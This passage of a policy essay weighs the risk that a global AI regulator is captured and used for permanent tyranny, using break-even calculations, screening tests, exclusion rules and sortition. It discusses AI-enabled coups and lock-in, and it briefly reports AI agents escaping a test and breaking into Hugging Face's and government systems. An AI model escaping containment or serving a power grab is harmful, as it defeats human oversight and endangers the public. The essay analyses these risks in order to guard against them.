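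The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Totalitarian regimes try to remake human behaviour by force, and in the twentieth century they killed more than 100 million civilians. The main regimes did not last long, but Caplan thinks they could have. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he became dictator, and only military defeat removed the Nazis. Communist rule in the Soviet Union and China was very secure while Stalin and Mao starved millions of people. It softened under later leaders, when conditions were better, partly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

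Caplan describes a dilemma for totalitarian rulers. If they stay in contact with freer countries, their own officials lose faith in the system. If they cut themselves off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, their officials stay more loyal but the country falls behind, until foreign powers can overthrow the regime at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have nothing to compare it with, and it could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks that a few totalitarian states sharing the world, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the regimes of the last century, because each would only have to keep pace with other stagnant societies.

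The law professor Ilya Somin wants people to be able to leave their governments, so he favours free trade and largely open borders and opposes world government. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, he argues that people choose a country more carefully than they choose a candidate, because moving is certain to change their lives and a single vote almost never changes an election. Governments that want to keep workers and investment also have a reason to treat them well. Somin admits that a world government might open borders that nation states keep closed. That would make it easier to move between regions, but people still could not leave the world government itself.

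A world regulator could take away many options even if it covered only AI or pathogens. It would not be a world government, and dissidents could still flee from one country to another. Modern supporters of world government have themselves mostly wanted gradual changes to global institutions rather than the abolition of sovereign states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*. But a company refused a licence could not move to a more permissive country, and researchers could not show that a forbidden design was safe by building it somewhere else. If the technology was decisive in war, whoever controlled the regulator could keep every other government permanently weak, even if those governments remained formally independent.

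Caplan doubts that a strong regulator would stay narrow. He argues, for example, that a global environmental agency with enough power to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. Somin adds that a world state might be more dangerous if it isn't called one, because voters would be slower to notice it and organise against it.

### How control could become permanent

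Lock-in occurs when people can no longer remove those in control or change their rules. No regime has achieved it. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, written for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare attributes the end of past totalitarian regimes to competition from other states, resistance at home, and the problem of succession. Clare thinks advanced AI could help a ruler overcome all three.

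Foreign armies defeated the Nazis, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. A state with much better AI than its rivals might be able to defeat them or frighten them into obedience, and then watch for anyone catching up. A captured global regime would make this easier, because its inspectors would already be in every important laboratory, with a legal right to be there.

Resistance at home limits even dictators, because they need the cooperation of soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this limit. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, and were loyal to one leader, strikes and disobedience would lose most of their force. The leader could eventually do without even the people who had supported the takeover. Davidson and colleagues mean AI that surpasses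 the best human experts in the relevant fields and can do physical work, which was far beyond the systems of early 2025.

Their argument is mainly about takeovers of national governments, but it also applies to a regulator. A corrupt director who wanted false inspection reports today would need many people to cooperate, and any of them could tell a journalist. If AI systems carried out the inspections and answered only to the director, there might be nobody to refuse or to leak the plan.

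Caplan considers succession the most important of the three. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives after Mao, and the Soviet Union collapsed under Gorbachev, whom the party leadership could have passed over for a hardliner. So Caplan worries less than many people do about surveillance. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat to it came from sceptics inside the party. He worries more about technology that could identify those sceptics or keep a ruler alive indefinitely.

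Some rulers have already tried to live longer. Kim Il-sung, the founder of North Korea, received blood transfusions from young people, and Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions on research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. Clare suggests that a ruler might not need a longer life, because an AI system could keep pursuing the ruler's goals after the ruler died, with error-correcting software to stop those goals from changing.

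None of this would be easy. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise, and future technology may also help resistance more than it helps rulers. The AI systems a ruler depended on might have goals of their own, and Davidson and colleagues think such systems could go on to seize power themselves. Davidson and colleagues also point out that if a ruler controlled only one state, other states could prevent lock-in. But a ruler who had captured a strong global regime might face no state able to do so.

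### Estimates of the risk

Caplan guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. He gives a figure because numbers make disagreements clearer, and he also says how it would change under various conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
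| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents are free to use it as they like | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

By this estimate, the number of countries matters far more than the technology. Caplan thinks any world government would begin democratically rather than through a tyrant's conquest, so his 25 per cent is close to an estimate of how often a democratic world government would turn totalitarian and stay that way.

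80,000 Hours estimates the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century by multiplying three factors:

1. a 25 per cent chance that AI and other technologies make permanent control technically possible;
2. a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group then tries to use them for this purpose;
3. a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds.

The product is about 0.3 per cent, or 1 in 330. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) puts the chance at "much less than 1%". Caplan's 5 per cent, spread evenly over ten centuries, comes to about 0.5 per cent per century, so the estimates are closer than they look. They differ slightly in scope, because 80,000 Hours also counts a regime that entrenches itself in one large country without ruling the world.

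The estimate is sensitive to its three factors, and doubling them all would raise it to 2.5 per cent. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus quotes the same article's estimate as about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the current figure. 80,000 Hours says it has updated the article in response to feedback. Althaus also questions the assumption that the rest of the world would resist, because autocracies often cooperate with one another. He thinks it much more likely, perhaps more than 1 per cent, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will permanently control a significant part of humanity's future, but not all of it.

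Neither overall estimate gives the chance that somebody would capture a global regime if governments created one. Both are low partly because a powerful world authority may never exist, and the third factor in 80,000 Hours' estimate is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects other countries to fight back. A strong regime would change both assumptions.

Somin comes closer to the relevant quantity by imagining a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any year. He says the risk over a century is 37 per cent, but that is the chance that the democracy survives (0.99 to the power of 100). The chance that it falls is 63 per cent. Somin has no evidence that 1 per cent is the right rate, but he gives a reason to fear a high one. Most of the world's people have never lived in a liberal democracy or have done so only briefly, and he thinks the average level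 of political development is closer to that of Germany in 1933 than to that of western Europe today.

### A break-even chance of capture

A simple calculation shows how low the chance of capture has to be before a regime is worth having. Treat the harm of a global catastrophe as 1, and let

- s be the amount by which a faithful regime reduces the chance of catastrophe,
- k be the chance that someone captures the regime, and
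- h be the harm that capture does, as a fraction of the harm of a catastrophe.

Suppose that capture ends the protection. The regime then provides its protection with probability 1 − k and does its harm with probability k, so it is worth having if

(1 − k)s > kh

which is the same as

k < s / (s + h)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regime would cut the chance of catastrophe over a century from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, and that its capture would be half as bad as the catastrophe. Then s is 0.04, h is 0.5, and the break-even value of k is 0.04/0.54, or about 7.4 per cent. If the chance of capture over the century is higher than that, the world is better off without the regime. If the chance of capture is the same every year, it would need to stay below about 1 in 1,300 per year.

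The break-even chance depends heavily on the other two numbers, as these illustrative values show.

| Reduction in catastrophe risk (s) | Capture a tenth as bad (h = 0.1) | Half as bad (h = 0.5) | Equally bad (h = 1) | Twice as bad (h = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 4 points | 28.6% | 7.4% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 20 points | 66.7% | 28.6% | 16.7% | 9.1% |

Much of the disagreement about global regimes is about s. Someone who accepts that the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, so that devastation is extremely likely without much stronger governance, might put s at 50 points. If capture is half as bad as catastrophe, they should accept a regime with up to an even chance of capture. Caplan grants that a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. But he doubts that it is, because few past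 problems proved as intolerable as people thought at the time. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he wrote that of all the catastrophes in the book, including AI and nanotechnology, only nuclear war gave him pause, and he told readers not to lose sleep over his own chapter.

Opinions about h differ at least as much. Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime, and about three-quarters of its people were still alive after three years. On that basis, even terrible rulers do less harm than extinction, provided that they eventually fall. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make h greater than 1. The value of h also depends on what the regime is meant to prevent. If the catastrophe meets only Bostrom's minimum for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, humanity could recover,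 and a permanent tyranny might be several times worse.

No one has good data on k, because no regime of this kind has existed. But the formula can be rearranged to show how much protection a regime would have to provide, which is more than kh/(1 − k). If a thousand years of tyranny is as bad as a catastrophe, a world government with Caplan's 25 per cent chance of becoming such a tyranny would need to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than 33 percentage points over the same period. With Somin's 1 per cent a year and an h of 0.5, the reduction over a century would have to be about 87 points, which is practically impossible. With the same h and a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, it would have to be only about 5 points.

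People who are unsure about k should use their average estimate rather than the one they think most likely. Someone who thinks 1 per cent and 20 per cent are equally likely should use 10.5 per cent, which is above the break-even point in the main example. The possibility of a very high k therefore counts for a lot, even for someone who suspects that k is low.

### Mild capture and total capture

The formula treats capture as a single event, but capture by a company that wants its rivals to wait longer for licences is much less harmful than capture by a tyrant, and probably much more common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that over a century a regime has a 30 per cent chance of commercial capture, which halves its protection and does a harm of 0.01, and a 2 per cent chance of capture that leads to lock-in, which ends its protection and does a harm of 1. If a faithful regime would reduce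 the risk of catastrophe by 4 points, this one would reduce it by about 3.3 points on average. The expected harm from capture is 2.3 points, 2 of them from lock-in, so the regime is still worth having by about 1 point.

Doubling the chance of commercial capture to 60 per cent would remove most of this gain but leave the regime slightly better than none. Doubling the chance of lock-in to 4 per cent would turn the gain into a loss of about 1 point. So a regime could be worthwhile despite a good deal of ordinary corruption, but a small increase in the risk of permanent tyranny could make it worse than none. The human rights bodies and Interpol provide plenty of evidence about ordinary capture but almost none about lock-in.

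### Whether a captured regime would still prevent catastrophe

A tyrant who controlled the regime might go on enforcing its safety rules, if only out of self-preservation. If m is the amount by which a captured regime reduces the chance of catastrophe, the regime is worth having if

k < s / (s + h − m)

In the main example, with s at 4 points and h at 0.5, the break-even chance of capture would rise only from 7.4 to 8 per cent if the captured regime gave full protection. If capture instead increased the risk of catastrophe by 10 points (m = −0.10), the break-even chance would fall to about 6.3 per cent. The changes are small because most of the damage comes from the tyranny itself. The tyrant's safety policy matters more when capture does less harm in other ways. With h at 0.1, the break-even chance is 40 per cent if the protection continues, 29 per cent if it ends and 17 per cent if the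 risk rises by 10 points.

Totalitarian governments have a mixed record on preventing disasters. Caplan points out that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Subordinates in such systems are afraid to report bad news, because a warning can sound like disloyalty. But Stalin's government developed nuclear weapons very quickly once he made them the priority. Caplan concludes that such governments tend to miss dangers in advance, but can sometimes respond more effectively than others once their leaders take a threat seriously. This makes them poorly suited to regulating a new technology, because much of that work is noticing dangers that nobody has seen before.

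A captor would also have reasons to take new risks. Rulers who depended on a technological lead might secretly develop the weapons they forbade to everyone else, and suppress vaccines or defences that could help a rebellion. In another chapter of the same book, Phoenix and Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology warn that a backlash against badly planned global controls could be especially dangerous, because people would have had little practice dealing with hostile uses of the technology. But if a captured regime eliminated its rivals, it would also end arms races between states, which are among the most likely causes of catastrophe. It is not even clear whether m would usually be positive or negative.

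### The case for doing without a world regulator

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer opposes any global regulatory authority for AI, calling such proposals "both unwise and unlikely to work". He argues that many countries would never give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were developing them. Enforcement could also create new dangers, since one prominent advocate of a ban had suggested that governments should consider airstrikes on data centres. And a regime that slowed research would delay technologies that reduce other risks. In the formula, s should therefore be the regime's net reduction in risk, after subtracting the risks it adds even when nobody has captured it.

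Thierer's two complaints apply to somewhat different regimes. A regulator that powerful countries ignore will do little good, but capturing it will not give anyone control of the world either. The danger of tyranny is greatest if the regulator works. A half-effective regime could still be worse than either for some purposes, because it would restrain the countries that obeyed it and leave the technology to those that did not.

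Thierer would rely on informal rules and constant communication between governments, companies and professional bodies. Somin would rely on agreements among a few major powers. He cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which has greatly reduced pollution that damages the ozone layer, and argues that the biggest economies could make similar progress on greenhouse gases even if small countries did not join.

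Such agreements create no world government that someone could capture, but they work much better against some dangers than others. A small country that goes on polluting adds only slightly to the damage, whereas an agreement among five major powers would not be enough if a single laboratory anywhere could release a pathogen that killed billions. Frontier AI is still closer to pollution, but falling costs would make it more like the pathogen.

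### Control without a regulator

The break-even formula compares a regulator that might be captured with a world in which nobody gains the power its captor would have. But someone might gain that power even without a regulator. Phoenix and Treder thought the first country to master molecular manufacturing would have every incentive to take the technology away from everyone else, and that the resulting struggle could produce a global dictator. They thought a lead of even a few months might be decisive. Davidson and colleagues think very rapid progress in AI could similarly allow one country to dominate the rest, so that whoever seized power in that country might effectively control the world.

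Caplan discussed this possibility with Bostrom, who suggested that a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI could lead to world government by force. Caplan replied that, with modern communications, no country could keep a monopoly on the breakthrough long enough. So far, events fit Caplan's view better. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not use them to take over the world, and in mid-2026 the leading Chinese AI models were only months behind the American ones. But a lead of a few months might be enough if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, and neither example covers that case.

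Let q be the chance that, without a regime, some firm or state comes to dominate the world and does as much harm as a captor would. If the regime would prevent this, it is worth having when

k < (s + qh) / (s + h)

If s is 4 points and h is 0.5, a q of 5 per cent raises the break-even chance of capture from 7.4 to 12 per cent, and a q of 10 per cent raises it to 17 per cent. If q is at least as large as k, the regime is worth having however bad tyranny would be, because creating it does not make tyranny more likely and may still prevent a catastrophe.

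However, the harm might differ between the two cases. Past dictators mostly rose through violence and intrigue. Someone who came to power through a lead in AI might need less of both and more technical foresight, so their values might be less bad than a typical dictator's. But the head of a company that won the race might be less accountable than a regulator's director, who would at least have started with a legal mandate and a set of rules.

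Bostrom admits that even an unused system of worldwide surveillance would be a step towards what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". But he also argues that if governments wait until a danger is obvious, they may build something much worse in a panic. A well-intentioned project begun in calmer times could reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism by making the emergency version unnecessary. This argument works only if the early project is harder to capture than the later one would be, and if it does not make a crisis more likely by starting a struggle over who will run it.

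The regime can prevent domination only if it can restrain the strongest competitor. A government far enough ahead to dominate the world without a regime may also be the one best able to capture the regime. Creating the regime early, while several states are still close rivals, would make both domination and capture less likely, because no state could yet dictate the terms. But close rivals also have the most to lose by letting in one another's inspectors.

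## The argument for excluding power-seekers, and the objections to it

A global regime is worth having only if the chance of capture is low enough, and an obvious way to lower it is to keep the likeliest captors out. An exclusion rule bars a class of actors from office, votes or influence in a regime. The argument for having one has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Power-seeking actors would misuse the regime.
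2. It is possible to identify them in advance.
3. The cost of keeping them out is acceptable.
4. So the regime should keep them out.

It is hard to tell which people are dangerous. Firms are easy to identify, but they know things that a regulator needs to learn. Some states are so important that a regime without them would achieve very little.

### Keeping malevolent people out

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue in detail for screening individuals to keep those with very high levels of narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy or sadism (pleasure in other people's suffering) out of powerful posts. They call such people malevolent, and their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

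Althaus and Baumann accept that ideology has probably mattered more in history than the personalities of leaders. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm, which suggests that character made some difference. They expect a malevolent person in charge of an advanced AI project to ignore more warning signs than other people would, and to be more willing to make threats. They call the evidence for some of the links between malevolent leaders and global risks fairly weak, and accept that hindsight may bias judgements of past leaders.

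Malevolent people and power-seekers are overlapping groups, but someone can want power and still treat people decently, and a malevolent person may not want to run anything. The first premise is more plausible for malevolent people than for power-seekers in general, because a decent person who enjoys being in charge might run a regulator well. Anyone who wants to exclude individuals would therefore do better to screen for malevolence than for power-seeking. But this would not exclude sincere, overconfident candidates, who may not be malevolent and could still cause a disaster by mistake.

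Malevolence is hard to detect. A clever candidate can lie on a questionnaire, and medical records are little better, because doctors mostly diagnose people whose behaviour has already got them into trouble. A widely used psychopathy checklist covers cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, but also impulsiveness, anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that cruel people who are self-controlled are probably more dangerous than those who are impulsive. Self-controlled people are also less likely to end up in prison or therapy, where researchers could study them.

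Personal impressions are unreliable too. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but he made a similar mistake himself when he added, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin."

Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop tests that candidates cannot easily fake. Former colleagues could rate a candidate, though a manipulative person may have charmed or bribed them. Investigators could look into the candidate's past. A few existing tests infer personality from how people perform a task, without telling them what the task measures, but these tests seem to have low validity. Brain scans might one day show that a person feels pleasure, or no distress, when others are in pain. But researchers would have to develop the scans using known psychopaths, and they might not work on people who had always avoided detection.

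Althaus and Baumann compare their proposal to top-secret security clearance. Investigators interview a candidate's former spouses, colleagues and neighbours, read psychiatric records and sometimes use a lie detector. Most people would not put up with this for an ordinary job but accept it when the stakes are high.

Such a test would be easier to introduce at a global regulator than in a national election, because the regulator's charter could make passing it a condition of appointment. But governments would have to agree to this, and some might want a ruthless director who would fight for their interests. The test would also cover only the regulator's staff, so a president who had never taken it could still pressure the director.

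### What a test could achieve

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply for posts at a global regulator and 50 of them are dangerous. A test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous candidates and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the rest. It rejects 135 people, 40 of them dangerous and 95 harmless. Of the 865 who pass, 10 are dangerous.

The regime then draws a 15-member board at random from those who passed. The chance that all 15 are harmless is about

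(855/865)^15 ≈ 0.84

so there is about a 16 per cent chance that the board includes at least one dangerous member. Without the test, the chance would be about 54 per cent. The table adds a stricter version of the test, and a case in which most of the dangerous candidates have learned to fake it.

| | Harmless people rejected | Dangerous people who pass | Chance that one person drawn at random is dangerous | Chance that a board of 15 includes a dangerous person |
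|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 50 | 5% | 54% |
| Test as described | 95 | 10 | 1.2% | 16% |
| Stricter test (catches 90%, wrongly rejects 30%) | 285 | 5 | 0.7% | 11% |
| Dangerous candidates fake the test (it catches 20%) | 95 | 40 | 4.5% | 50% |

If candidates can fake the test, it gives hardly any protection but still unfairly excludes just as many harmless people from posts. A stricter test protects a little better, but it excludes three times as many harmless people.

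Whether a 16 per cent chance is tolerable depends on what one member can do alone. If the board decides everything by majority, the other members can outvote a single dangerous one, and the chance of drawing eight or more dangerous members is less than one in a million, even without a test. But a 16 per cent chance is alarming if any member can leak inspection reports or issue an emergency order without the others' agreement.

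The test looks better with a random draw than it would in a contest for office, where dangerous candidates may try harder than others. Suppose the regime needs one director, and each dangerous candidate is five times as likely to win the post as each harmless one. The test then cuts the chance of a dangerous director from about 21 per cent to 5.5 per cent, but a lottery among all 1,000 applicants, without the test, would cut it to 5 per cent.

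### Companies as witnesses and as judges

A regulator can stop a company from ruling on its own licence without knowing the company's motives. Judges who own shares in a company should not hear its case, however honest they are. Similar conflict-of-interest rules could bar AI companies, their employees and their shareholders from taking part in the regulator's decisions, and public records would usually identify them.

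The main objection is that the companies understand the technology best. On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council heard from three chief executives at a meeting on AI convened by France: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman told the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested three things: narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons; evaluation methods that keep pace with the technology; and common global standards for testing models.

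Delangue could describe a kind of break-in that few other people had experienced. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools were more restricted. Anyone who wants to restrict AI models should know this, but a regulator that refused to listen to companies might not hear about it.

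Delangue and Amodei may both have been entirely sincere, but their advice also suited their own interests. Delangue recommended open models as a remedy for unequal power, and his company hosts open models. Amodei recommended common testing standards, which would probably be easier for Anthropic to meet than for a small competitor.

A commentary in IPS Journal complains that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was the only briefer from outside the industry. Bengio co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, and the UN Security Council could also have invited his co-chair, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent". *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also asked for licensing of frontier AI. So the Council did not depend on the companies for a warning or for a proposal stronger than common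 standards.

Outsiders can also find things that companies miss. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts how researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had gained access in the middle of the year to websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial regulator. OpenAI had not noticed. Keeping companies out of decisions may therefore do less harm than their expertise suggests.

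The executives could speak but not vote at the Security Council, and a regulator could treat companies the same way. It would lose much more by refusing to hire anyone who had ever worked for an AI company than by denying companies a vote. It could instead require recruits to sell their shares in AI companies and to stay out of the industry for a few years after leaving the regulator. Those conditions would put off some good candidates, but they would make it harder for a company to reward an official for a favourable decision.

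Six days after the meeting, the American government endorsed an arrangement that gives companies a much larger role. On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains, the accord asks developers of frontier models for four layers of control:

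- internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's own board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. So it seems each company will hire its own auditor, and the accord does not require anyone outside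 the company to see the results.

American boards also hire the auditors who check their companies' accounts. But after Enron collapsed, Congress set up a public body to inspect those auditors' work, and the accord has no equivalent. Desai (2026), in a commentary on the accord in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. It is a good question, though her firm sells AI audits and could gain from an accreditation rule.

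One argument for the accord is that directors have strong reasons to prevent a disaster that could ruin their company, and can order changes faster than a regulator can. But they also have reasons to avoid delays. Görgen, a critic of the accord, cites a New York Times report that months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI employees warned managers that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. They were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Conflict-of-interest rules exist to deal with this kind of pressure.

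Admitting only some companies creates another problem. In early August the largest AI firms met officials at the White House to discuss rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. A regulator that needs industry advice should take it from small companies as well as large ones, and publish as much of that advice as possible.

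### States that a regime cannot leave out

A regime gains no control over a state's laboratories by barring the state from membership. This is a serious drawback of exclusion when the state is a leader in the technology.

The governments of the United States and China could both easily appear on a list of states that want to dominate AI, and each would probably name the other as the power-seeker. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes Trump as saying that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else, "and we're going to keep it that way". At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of a "quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

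A regime that barred both states would be hard to misuse, but mainly because it would control so little. If it barred only one, the excluded state would see the regime as a hostile alliance and might speed up its own work. The third premise therefore fails for the two states that matter most.

Neither country is trying to take over a global AI regulator. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and rejected any global regulatory scheme. Fu called for more international cooperation, but also wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology. The two governments have discussed something much smaller, a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. Advocates of a global regime have to persuade both countries to join, and influence over the regime's decisions is one of the few things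 they can offer.

Excluding a small state does less harm than excluding a large one, at least while small states have few advanced laboratories. But a state without a vote has less reason to admit inspectors, and this would become a serious problem if dangerous models became cheap to build.

A regime could instead exclude every state from decisions about itself. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, a treaty against bribing foreign officials, members review how well each country enforces the law. They approve the reviews by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block its own report. The commentary in IPS Journal suggests a similar technical body for AI. Consensus minus one would apply equally to the United States, China and everyone else, and nobody would have to accuse either power of wanting control. But a country would need only one ally to block a report. A majority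 vote that excluded the country concerned would be harder to obstruct, but great powers would be less likely to accept it.

Rules of this kind can also fall out of use. The UN Charter requires a Security Council member involved in a dispute to abstain from certain votes about it, but members have mostly ignored this rule for decades.

### Who applies the rule

An exclusion rule requires somebody to decide which actors are too dangerous to admit. Whoever decides can keep rivals out and let friends in, which is a large part of the power the rule was meant to deny to power-seekers. Ambitious people would have good reason to seek control of the screening committee. Appointing a second committee to screen the first would not solve the problem, because they would have the same reason to seek control of that one.

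Althaus and Baumann recognise this danger and warn that governments might falsely label political opponents as psychopaths. They are especially worried about future genetic technology, because a ruler could call every form of independence an "antisocial tendency" and try to breed it out of the population.

An imperfect test makes abuse easier to hide. In the example above, honest administrators would reject 95 harmless people by mistake. If a corrupt administrator added five political opponents to the list, outsiders would struggle to tell those five from the 95 rejected by mistake.

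A milder example comes from recent American policy. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that, before the September accord, Trump administration officials were sceptical of the outside groups best suited to evaluate AI models because of the groups' ideological leanings. Many evaluators had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. The officials may have sincerely believed that these evaluators would use safety reviews to gain control over the industry, but the evaluators could just as easily have suspected the officials of wanting that control for themselves. Trump eventually endorsed outside audits without a rule about who could carry them out.

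The objection is strongest against exclusion rules that leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them.

A rule against people who want power for its own sake depends almost entirely on the judgement of those who enforce it. Structural power-seeking looks the same from outside as wanting power for its own sake, so an accuser can always find evidence and the accused can never disprove the charge. A reliable personality test would help, particularly if laboratories in rival countries scored the results without knowing whose they were, but someone would still have to choose the pass mark. No such test is available, and until one is, a rule about motives gives its enforcers too much power.

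A regime could bar actors for their conduct, such as hiding an accident, bribing an inspector or building a forbidden weapon. Other people can check the evidence, and the accused can dispute it. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, but did not notify the government until 10 September. A regime could remove any company that takes more than three days to report such an incident from the committee that writes reporting rules, without having to establish whether the company was hiding something or was merely disorganised.

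Conduct rules still need an honest investigator. If members decide guilt by voting, they may side with their allies, which was one of the concerns about suspensions from the Human Rights Council. An independent court would be safer but slower. These rules also don't stop a power-seeker who behaves well until he gets the job.

The simplest rules exclude actors based on the posts or interests they hold. They might bar shareholders in AI companies, serving government ministers, and countries that are themselves under review. Public records can usually settle whether a rule applies, so the person applying it has little discretion to trade for favours. A malevolent person with no shares would pass easily, but would have less to gain from corrupt decisions.

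People can still abuse such a rule when they write it. A government that wanted to silence its critics could bar anyone who had worked for a charity with foreign donors, and then enforce the rule consistently. The best protection is to fix the list of barred positions in the regime's charter before anyone knows who will be competing for office, and to make the list hard to change. The charter should also let no one grant exceptions, because exceptions would bring back the discretion the rule was meant to remove.

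Rules about position withstand the objection best, though rules about conduct can also withstand it if an independent court establishes the facts. Neither addresses informal influence. As of November 2026, staff at the American government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A rule about who may hold office would not prevent this, because officials can lose their independence even if no one new is appointed.

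### People whom the rule wrongly bars

In the example, about 70 per cent of the people the test rejects are harmless. The share would be higher if dangerous people were rarer. If only five of the 1,000 applicants were dangerous, the test would reject about 100 harmless people to catch four dangerous ones.

Rejecting some harmless people by mistake may be acceptable for a small number of very powerful posts. Nobody has a right to run a global regulator, and employers often turn down good candidates for worse reasons. Excluding a candidate therefore doesn't require the near certainty that a court needs to send someone to prison. But if the reason for a rejection became public, a harmless person rejected by mistake could lose friends and future work. The regime should keep results confidential and use the test only for posts where one bad appointment could do great harm.

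Althaus and Baumann also discuss the objection that using a personality test means judging people for traits they cannot change instead of for what they have done. They reply that employers already select for partly innate qualities such as intelligence. However, a low intelligence score does not suggest that someone is wicked. A rule against owning shares is easier to accept because it implies nothing bad about anyone, and people can sell their shares.

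An appeal would help people whom the test wrongly rejects, but would reduce safety somewhat. Suppose that everyone who fails can take a second test with the same error rates, and that the two tests' errors are unrelated. Only about 10 of the 95 harmless people who failed the first test would fail again, but 8 of the 40 dangerous people would pass, raising the chance of a dangerous member on the board from 16 to about 25 per cent. This seems worthwhile for a board that decides by majority, but may not be for a director with emergency powers. In practice, the second test would probably repeat many of the first test's mistakes, so an appeal would clear fewer people, both harmless and dangerous.

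Rules that exclude companies for their conduct should also let them return. A company that once hid an accident may have new managers, and a permanent ban would give it little reason to improve. It would have more reason if the ban ended after several years of clean inspections.

Rules that exclude people because of their position can also be unfair, especially when people cannot leave that position. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 shut out Anthropic's foreign employees without anyone having to accuse them of anything, and they could not have lifted the ban through good conduct.

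## Choosing officials by lot, rotation and other methods that do not reward ambition

An exclusion rule works only if somebody can identify the people it should exclude. Sortition, or choosing officeholders by lottery, avoids that problem by giving ambitious people the same chance as everyone else. In most contests, effort improves a candidate's chances. If ten candidates compete for a post and their chances are proportional to their efforts, a candidate who works twice as hard as each of her rivals has a chance of 2 in 11, or 18 per cent. In a lottery among the same ten people, she has a 10 per cent chance however hard she works. One premise of the argument that power-seekers tend to win control is that effort wins office, and a lottery removes that premise.

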